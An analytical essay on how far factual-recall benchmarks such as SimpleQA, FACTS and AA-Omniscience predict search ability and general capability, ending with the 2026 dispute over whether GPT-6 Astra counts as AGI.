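Models' recall rankings agree only weakly with their search and grounding rankings. In the published scores for all 15 models, the rank correlation is 0.23 between recall and search and 0.28 between recall and grounding. By comparison, Epoch AI found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second on recall but thirteenth on search, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked tenth on recall and sixth on search.

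With only 15 models, the measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The models were also all recent commercial ones, and a narrow range of ability weakens correlations. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and for some groups of questions kept only those that a Gemini model failed even with search. This probably lowered the Gemini models' search scores. Without the three Gemini models, the correlation rises to 0.32, which is still weak.

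Search and grounding hardly correlate with each other either, at 0.04. If the low correlation between recall and search shows that recall is a separate skill, then by the same argument, grounding is separate from search, even though both require a model to read text and answer from it. FACTS may just measure several fairly specific behaviours, including how strictly a model follows an instruction to use only the document.

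The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini shrinks from 40 points on recall to 10 on search. Part of this narrowing comes from GPT-5 mini declining to answer 68% of the recall questions. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 led by 15 points on recall and trailed by 2 on search. The two tests also use different questions, so the comparison can't show exactly how much search helped, but it does show that a model with a very low recall score can search competently.

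### Can facts be kept outside the model?

If search can replace most recall, a developer might deliberately build a model that stores few facts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed this in a 2025 post. His "cognitive core" would have a few billion parameters, use tools heavily, and give up encyclopedic knowledge for greater capability. In his example, the model wouldn't know when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look up the date.

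Pairing a small model with a searchable database is attractive because recall improves only slowly as models grow, whereas a database can store billions of facts, such as founding years, at little expense. The database's owner can correct a wrong entry without retraining the model. A small model is also cheaper to run and fits on a personal computer.

Researchers have tried to train models to look up facts from the start of training. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed "limited memory" language models, whose training text contains lookups in an outside database just before certain facts. The training procedure ignores the model's errors on the values that the database returns, so it doesn't push the model to memorise them. The model is still trained to write the lookups, so it learns when to look something up and what to search for. Cohen and colleagues' models without names show that withholding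 facts can leave simple reasoning intact, but a model also needs this lookup skill to make up for the missing facts.

Some small models already search well. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained for search and other tool use. Its developers report a score of 69.9 on GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks, and say that it matches or beats many larger search agents. A model this small can store relatively few obscure facts, so the results are good evidence that an agent doesn't need a vast store of facts to do well on these tests. They are weaker evidence about search tasks unlike the ones the developers prepared it for.

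A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that developers can improve search without greatly increasing how much a model stores. R1-0528 and its successor V3.1 have the same number of parameters and descend from the same base model. With search, they score similarly on SimpleQA, at 92.3% and 93.4%. On BrowseComp, which tests facts that are very hard to find, DeepSeek reports 8.9% for R1-0528 and 30.0% for V3.1. The company credits later training for V3.1's better use of tools. Some of the gain may come from the different search software DeepSeek used for the two models, and V3.1 also trained on more long documents.

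### What a model must know before it can search

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis take the opposite view. They argue that a model needs stored knowledge to search well, and that a model with more stored knowledge can save time and money by searching less. They illustrate these claims with an example conversation but don't test them.

Knowledge could help a model at nearly every step of a search. One test question has the answer "NAS", which in the study of institutions stands for "Network of Action Situations". If a researcher in that field asks for recent work on NAS, a model that knows the term only as network-attached storage will write a useless query. Background knowledge also helps a model notice errors. If a web page gives an adult dose of a common drug as 500 grams, a model that knows roughly how much people take will suspect a misprint for milligrams, while one that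 doesn't may copy the figure.

The first mistake is fairly easy to fix, since pages about computer hardware would show the model that it had the wrong topic. The second is more dangerous because nothing in the result would prompt the model to search again.

FACTS gives little support to the claim that better recall saves searches. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores on both recall and search, and made 3.4 searches per question compared with GPT-5's 4.3. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also made 3.4 and had the lowest search score of all 15 models. A model may make few searches because it recalls many facts or because it stops before finding the answer.

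Both examples involve general background, such as the vocabulary of a field or the usual size of a dose. Knowing when a small museum opened would rarely help a model search for anything else. Karpathy's proposal also assumes that the model recognises William the Conqueror. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how much background is enough. It is also uncertain whether a developer can keep that background while dropping obscure facts, because both tend to increase with model size.

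### Browsing questions that models answer from memory

Models can answer many questions in browsing benchmarks without searching, so these benchmarks don't test search alone. BrowseComp's questions describe something through a chain of obscure clues, and people who try them often give up after two hours. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave these questions to six models without tools and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5%. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, and scores without search vary greatly between models and set-ups. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), an unnamed model scored zero without documents and 79% with the full search system on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark that replaces the web with a fixed library.

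*LiveBrowseComp* then removed every document that supported the right answer from that library, so the models could still search but would find only irrelevant or misleading documents. Their average score was 6.2%, down from 26.1% without search. The models had evidently abandoned many answers they could have given from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a failure of search agents that mostly look for confirmation of their own guesses. That may be too harsh, since an agent that finds no support for a guess has some reason to drop it.

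Records of the searches give better evidence that stored knowledge guides them. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Stored knowledge therefore helps an agent think of candidates to check, as Artificial Analysis's argument implies, but it can also keep the agent pursuing a wrong answer.

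To remove the advantage of memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the 11 models tested scored 28–43%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved almost the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the answers to the new questions don't seem much harder to find.

The rankings changed too, with DeepSeek V3.2 rising from last place to sixth, but they changed less than the paper suggests. Model ranks on the old and new questions still correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, so doing well on BrowseComp remains a fairly good sign that a model is good at finding new facts.

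Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro on BrowseComp by 24 points. With tools, its lead was only 3 points, and on the new questions it trailed by 10. The model that could answer more questions from memory was therefore the weaker searcher. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoBrowseComp* that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web. MiniMax's high score without tools may partly come from having seen those answers, in which case it is weak evidence of how many facts the model has stored overall.

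Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger models still do better when they can't rely on remembering the answers. They created 400 English questions about facts from 2026 and tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

| Total parameters | Without tools | With search tools |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2.8% | 25.0% |
| 35 billion | 0.8% | 29.2% |
| 122 billion | 2.9% | 29.2% |
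| 397 billion | 2.9% | 42.0% |

All four models knew almost none of the answers, but the largest found far more of them by searching than the smallest did. This suggests that general capability affects search, or that background knowledge does, since some clues in the questions predate 2026 and may be familiar to a model. The results can't separate these explanations because a larger model usually has more of both.

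Task length helps explain why models converge on SimpleQA but not here. If a strong model completed each round of searching correctly 97% of the time and a weak one 90%, they would be 7 points apart on a question that needs one round. On a question that needs ten independent rounds, the strong model would succeed 74% of the time and the weak one 35%.

Browsing scores also depend on practical limits that have little to do with knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at its high reasoning setting but 16.5% at the maximum, where it exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls on about three quarters of the questions.

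A better experiment would be to train two models of equal size with the same methods, withhold obscure facts from one, and give both the same search engine. If they searched equally well for new information, developers could drop those facts and lose little. If the less informed model did worse, researchers could see from its queries and choice of sources where it had needed the missing knowledge.

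### When a task supplies the facts, and when nobody searches

Many agentic tests supply the facts an agent needs, so they don't measure closed-book recall. In τ³-Banking, which Artificial Analysis runs, an agent handles customers' requests by finding the right rule in a large, disorganised collection of documents and carrying out the right steps. In GDPval-AA, agents do work from 44 occupations and can browse the web. Harvey LAB-AA gives agents legal assignments and checks the results against the source documents, and work with a serious invented claim gets no credit. A model that can't recall an old court case could do well on all three tests if it finds the relevant text and reads it carefully.

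Other agentic tests still depend on recall. AA-3D has agents build interactive scenes with a programming library, and CritPt v2 has them solve physics research problems. Neither allows internet access, so agents must remember how the library's functions work or which method suits a problem. But most of this knowledge appears in many texts, unlike the long-tail facts in SimpleQA.

Recall of obscure facts is most important in real work when nothing in the task suggests looking something up. One AA-Omniscience question is about a 2020 Privy Council case on damages for breach of contract. A user who wants a contract clause on damages probably won't mention that case. A model that has stored it may take it into account, but one that hasn't could write a fluent clause without searching, because the request looks like an ordinary writing task. The same can happen when a programmer asks for code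 and the usual function has a little-known security flaw.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan found some evidence that models rely on cues in a question's wording to decide when to search. They scored each model by roughly the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it didn't search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 when the question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57–0.58 when it didn't. Part of the difference may be because the questions without cues were harder, since the score also falls when a model searches but gets the wrong answer. These were all direct questions about facts, and a request to draft a clause gives a model even less reason to search.

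Developers can reduce the problem by having an agent search routinely, such as by looking for recent cases before it drafts any clause. This takes time and money on every task, and it works only for the kinds of missing fact that somebody anticipated.

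## What does one recall score show about AGI?

Whether a recall score counts for or against artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on what the term means. Roughly, AGI is an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers and companies have tried to define it more precisely, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed it as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A model's failure to recall when a small museum opened matters more under some of these definitions than under others.

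### Matching a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and give each a weight of 10%. By their definition, a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
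| General knowledge | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Memory retrieval: fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Memory retrieval: avoiding hallucinations | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Storing new memories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| The other six abilities | 60 | 15 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge here means facts that most well-educated people have come across, such as the aims of the Congress of Vienna. The founding year of a small museum isn't general knowledge, so a model loses no points for admitting it doesn't know the year. A model that makes up obscure facts like this can lose 4 points, because it earns them only if its hallucination rate on SimpleQA is below 5% without tools.

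The wording doesn't specify whether the 5% is a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't get right. Either way, a model that knew none of the obscure facts would pass if it declined every question, so the test measures restraint.

Only 100% counts as AGI, so failing this one test rules a system out. Failing any other item does too, including drawing circles too slowly with a mouse. Hallucinations accounted for only 4 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% describes a highly proficient person rather than a typical graduate, so many people would also fall short. They recommend reporting the ten scores separately because a total can hide a serious weakness.

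Recall is separate from long-term memory storage, which covers new information a system picks up in use, such as the name of someone it met yesterday. A model could recall every fact in its training text and still score zero on long-term memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search for the memory tests. They call reliance on search a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that hides a weakness elsewhere. They think it hides both unreliable access to stored facts and the lack of any memory of the system's own experiences. The argument is strong for experiences, since an assistant can't use a public search engine to find out what a client asked for last week. It is weaker for the museum example, because a well-educated adult would look that up too.

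### Learning quickly and doing valuable work

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, proposed a very different standard in 2019. As Krakauer summarises the argument, a benchmark score measures skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Whether a model recalls or misses a fact shows almost nothing about that efficiency, since stored facts can come from more training data.

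Factual recall is indirectly connected to AGI through learning efficiency. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed up to 1,000 exposures to each fact to use their full capacity, whereas a person sometimes remembers a name after hearing it once. If a model couldn't recall a fact after 500 exposures, that would be a sign of inefficient learning. But a recall score doesn't show how often each fact appeared in training, so it can't distinguish a model that learns slowly from one that never saw the fact.

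OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Under this definition, recall matters only when it affects the work. People can look things up in most jobs, so the harmful failures are those where nobody thinks to search.

Critics object to the economic standard itself. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

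People who accept the economic standard can still test it in very different ways. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA covers 44 occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limit *GDPx* to the fields where they expect advanced AI to be most profitable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on GDPx in early November 2026. The tasks are very hard by design, so this score doesn't estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do.

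### How far should one result move an opinion?

Outside the strict checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues, a recall score is evidence about general capability, not a verdict on it. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. In its odds form,

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result if generally capable) / P(result if narrow)

The odds are the probability that a system is generally capable divided by the probability that it is narrow (good at only some things). The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a generally capable system and a narrow one are about equally likely to produce a result, the ratio is close to 1 and the result hardly changes the odds.

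The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In each row, the observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is generally capable (odds of 0.25).

| Result | Chance if generally capable | Chance if narrow | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one obscure fact | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 18% |
| Misses one fact that nearly everyone knows | 0.1% | 2% | 0.05 | 1% |
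| Misses at least one such fact in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 0.63 | 14% |
| Has one of the best recall scores | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |

Missing a museum date lowers the probability only from 20% to 18%, because both kinds of system usually miss such dates. Missing a single capital city lowers it far more. Obscure questions help compare recall among strong models, but failing an easy question is stronger evidence that something is seriously wrong.

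The third row shows what happens when someone searches for failures. If a critic asks 1,000 easy questions and publishes the one the model got wrong, the example loses most of its force, since even a very reliable system will probably slip once. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. Walsh was responding to the idea that Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. One lasting failure would refute that idea, but it would show much less about how broadly capable Astra is.

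A long list of missed facts can also look like stronger evidence than it is, because the misses aren't independent. A small model misses most of them because it has little room for rare facts. If an observer counted each miss as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.86, 100 misses would divide the odds by several million. The observer should instead treat the whole score as one result and ask how often capable systems and narrow systems get a score like that.

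The likelihoods should also reflect what the observer already knows. Li found that size largely predicts how well an open model recalls facts. Someone who knows that a model has 8 billion parameters already expects poor recall, and learns little when a test confirms it. If the model had much worse recall than others of its size and training, the result would be more surprising, though poor training text or frequent refusals could still explain it. If a system has already completed many kinds of difficult work, its recall score matters only to the extent that it predicts something those results don't already show.

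### From a score to an ability

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, and don't really care how well it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

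An argument from a recall score to AGI has to connect the score to stored knowledge, stored knowledge to general capability, and general capability to AGI. The score measures stored knowledge fairly well if the tester makes every model guess, and less well otherwise. Stored knowledge is linked to general capability, but much of that link is due to model size. The last step depends on the definition of AGI, and many people who argue about AGI never say which one they mean.

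Kearns's results suggest caution in linking recall scores to general capability. A standard factor analysis of open models' scores produced one dominant factor, which seemed to be mostly a proxy for parameter count. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities but isn't one of them. It fitted the data better than the factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on scaling laws. Differences in scores can therefore look like differences in general ability when they mostly reflect model size, and recall is the ability that depends most on size.

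Even if recall and reasoning correlate strongly across models, one model's recall score reveals little about its reasoning. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 and both abilities follow a bell curve. A model whose recall is one standard deviation below average would then be expected to be 0.7 standard deviations below average at reasoning. But the spread around that estimate is √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71 standard deviations, so roughly one such model in six would be above average at reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini was a real example in early 2025, with poor recall but excellent competition mathematics.

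An ability can also be necessary for AGI, or typical of capable systems, without being most of what AGI requires. Hendrycks and colleagues list hallucinations among the problems that must be solved before any system reaches 100%, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure distance to AGI. A developer could gain 4 points by fixing hallucinations, while a system that couldn't learn anything new would still be 10 points short.

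### What would people score?

It would help to know how people do on the same obscure questions without looking anything up. The 94.4% agreement that OpenAI reported for SimpleQA doesn't show this, because the people answering could browse the web. A closed-book human score would surely be far lower.

Suppose a lawyer can answer 30% of the questions on one of AA-Omniscience's 42 topics and 1% of those on each of the others. If every topic had the same number of questions, the lawyer's accuracy would be (30 + 41 × 1)/42, or about 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16% of the original questions correctly, about nine times the lawyer's accuracy. The lawyer's percentages on each topic are guesses, but doubling them all would raise the lawyer's accuracy to only about 3.4%.

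Low recall of obscure facts is not good evidence against general intelligence, since nearly every human being has it. The lawyer would differ from most leading models by abstaining more often. If the lawyer answered another 3% of the questions wrong and declined the rest, the lawyer's hallucination rate would be about 3%, close to Gemini 4 Argon's and far below those of most leading models.

Human norms can also make a model seem more generally capable than it is. In people, broad knowledge is a reasonable sign of broader ability, so a machine that can discuss medicine, law and programming seems intelligent in general. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, based on its performance on new tasks in fields like these. Their tasks tested problem-solving as well as knowledge, and "sparks" was a fairly modest word. But two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues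 gave the same model 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very unusual in a person.

Recall scores should be interpreted against those of other models, preferably models of similar size and age. These comparisons also have limits. Krakauer points out that models, unlike people who take an intelligence test, aren't independent samples from a population. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers design them to beat earlier models on known tests.

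### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap" and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide for themselves. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI didn't officially call Astra AGI.

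A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* noted that the same post promoted Nvidia's chips, more than 100,000 of which OpenAI had used to develop Astra. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to judge it by the evidence rather than by his standing.

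Some of the evidence was awkward for both men. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, 서 (2026) reported that this score placed Astra joint fifth among 202 models.

The two models reached equal totals with quite different scores on individual tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine tests in that version of the Index, including AA-Omniscience. The table compares the two models on some of these tests and on three measures outside the Index.

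| Measure | Part of the Index? | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Yes | up 4 points |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Yes | down from 92% to 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | up 6 points |
| GDPval-AA v2 (work from 44 occupations) | Yes | down about 80 Elo points |
| Customer support, scientific programming and long documents | Yes | down 2–3 points each |
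| AA-Briefcase (projects lasting several weeks) | No | up about 80 Elo points |
| Coding Agent Index | No | up 2 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | up from 162 to 166 |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, Sol's 80-point lead over Astra on GDPval-AA means that judges would prefer Sol's work in about 61% of comparisons. OpenAI created the dataset behind GDPval-AA to measure economically valuable tasks, so the result is awkward for anyone claiming AGI under OpenAI's economic definition. But Astra had a lead of the same size on AA-Briefcase, which also tests office work. The two results don't settle whether such a claim is true, and comparing Astra with Sol can't show whether either model outperforms people.

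Depending on the choice of index, OpenAI could also appear to have taken the lead or to have stood still. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra came first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 5 points.

Astra's improvement on AA-Omniscience, a recall test, was among its largest. Anyone who cited the flat Index score as evidence against AGI was therefore using a total that the recall test had helped to raise. Astra would have looked like a large step forward on the recall results alone.

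### Choosing the test after the result

서 reported that one Reddit user questioned how far anyone could trust the Artificial Analysis index if Astra and Sol had the same score. The news site The Decoder complained that existing benchmarks had failed to capture Astra's real progress. The index may have missed something, but if a benchmark loses credibility whenever it fails to show a leap, no benchmark result could be evidence against a leap.

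OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing favourable tests. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with areas in which Astra was outstanding: very hard mathematics, the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, finding and exploiting software flaws, and operating a computer. LeMagIT's more sceptical *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) opened with independent evaluations that found no major advance, though its summary also acknowledged a significant reduction in hallucinations and strong results in programming.

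With enough tests, someone can nearly always find one that supports their view. Suppose a new model is no worse than the old one, but each of nine tests has a 10% chance of showing a drop through noise. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one drop is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If they are positively correlated, the chance is lower, but still too high for a single hand-picked drop to be much evidence that the new model is worse.

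Committing to a test in advance avoids this problem. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks for AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he wasn't aware of any AI that had succeeded at any of them by September 2026. The bet doesn't prove that those tasks are the right ones for AGI, but neither man could have picked them to suit Astra's results, whereas most of the evidence in the September dispute could have been picked that way.

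### Taking a high score as proof

Some of the enthusiasm for Astra was based on ARC-AGI-3, a test that presents unfamiliar game-like environments a system must work out for itself. This brings it closer to Chollet's definition than a recall test. Brockman declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated on launch day. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of its levels.

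The foundation nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh also told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers one specific part of intelligence. Marcus called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A score of 68% on a test of stored facts certainly isn't enough to show AGI if a nearly perfect score on a test of learning new rules isn't.

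Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result also depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99% with one adapted to OpenAI's service. A month earlier, according to Franzen, Nvidia had reported 100% on the test's public environments with its own agent software. A score of this kind measures the model and its software together.

Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, which is a claim about a system with tools. A closed-book recall test doesn't measure that system, so it is poor evidence against his claim. The test would be relevant to a claim about what the weights contain, or to a definition of AGI that deliberately excludes search, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It is also a mistake to credit the weights with answers that came from a search engine.

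### Misreading the recall score itself

The AA-Omniscience net score is often the most prominent number from the test, and people can easily mistake it for a measure of knowledge. Even Jackson and colleagues nearly made this mistake in 2025.

The step from Sol to Astra shows how large the error can be. Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose by 4 points, but the text of its article doesn't give either model's accuracy, so this example uses hypothetical figures of 50% for Sol and 54% for Astra.

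Sol: 50 − 0.92 × 50 = 4

Astra: 54 − 0.51 × 46 = 30.5

The net score would rise by more than 26 points, 4 from additional correct answers and 22.5 from fewer wrong ones. Someone who treated the net score as a measure of knowledge would think Astra had learned a huge number of facts, when most of the change came from guessing less often.

Scores also go out of date. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's leading model was 92% until September 2026 and 51% after Astra's release. Similarly, the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 dates from October 2025 and isn't an estimate for the models of late 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a strong claim to AGI fails under the well-educated-adult standard, but it limits that conclusion to the systems that the 2025 study evaluated.

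A newer score can be just as misleading if the test or its instructions have changed. A fair citation would state the exact model, the test version, the date and whether the model could abstain, which takes only a sentence. Few arguments about AGI include all of this.

### The best case for citing recall failures

Confident false answers are a better argument against a model's general capability than missing facts are. A model that keeps giving such answers after a clear instruction to admit ignorance may lack a reliable way of checking itself. That would matter far beyond factual recall, because any system that works alone for hours has to detect which of its own conclusions are doubtful, whether they concern a date, a step in a proof or the cause of a software fault.

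Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a system has a 2% chance of making a serious error on each. Without checking its work, it completes the task correctly about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If it catches and corrects nine in ten errors, this rises to about 96% (0.998²⁰). Two systems with the same knowledge and skill could therefore differ greatly in how much work people can safely give them. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous, so a lack of self-checking would count against a system under that economic standard as well as under the one from Hendrycks and colleagues.

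This argument also holds against the usual objection that a model can search, because the model must first detect that its answer may be wrong. One test question from Hendrycks and colleagues asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought in South Africa, but a model that accepts the premise may describe the strategy without searching.

The argument's weakness is that hallucination rates seem to depend heavily on what developers train models to do when unsure. Astra's rate was 41 points lower than Sol's, but both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index. If the rate closely tracked a general ability to self-check, we might expect Astra to do clearly better on long tasks too. It did better than Sol on AA-Briefcase and programming, but worse on GDPval-AA and customer support.

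A closed-book question also gives a model nothing to check its answer against, whereas the environment in ARC-AGI-3 responds to every action. In posts that Marcus reproduces, the ARC Prize Foundation described how Astra wrote compact notes on the state of each environment and matched particular operations to exact controls. The same model gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to half the obscure questions it couldn't get right. It could evidently build and use an accurate picture of an unfamiliar situation when it got feedback, even though it often guessed when it didn't. But a lot of real work gives little immediate feedback.

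To make a good case that a model is not generally capable, a critic would need to show that its errors persist and extend beyond factual recall. A tester could give the model factual questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, state the penalty for a wrong answer each time, and let it decline or check its work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generally capable system had a 5% chance of remaining confidently wrong across all three kinds of task, and a narrow one had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 0.1, so this result would lower the probability that the system is generally capable from 20% to about 2%, compared with 18% after a missed museum date.
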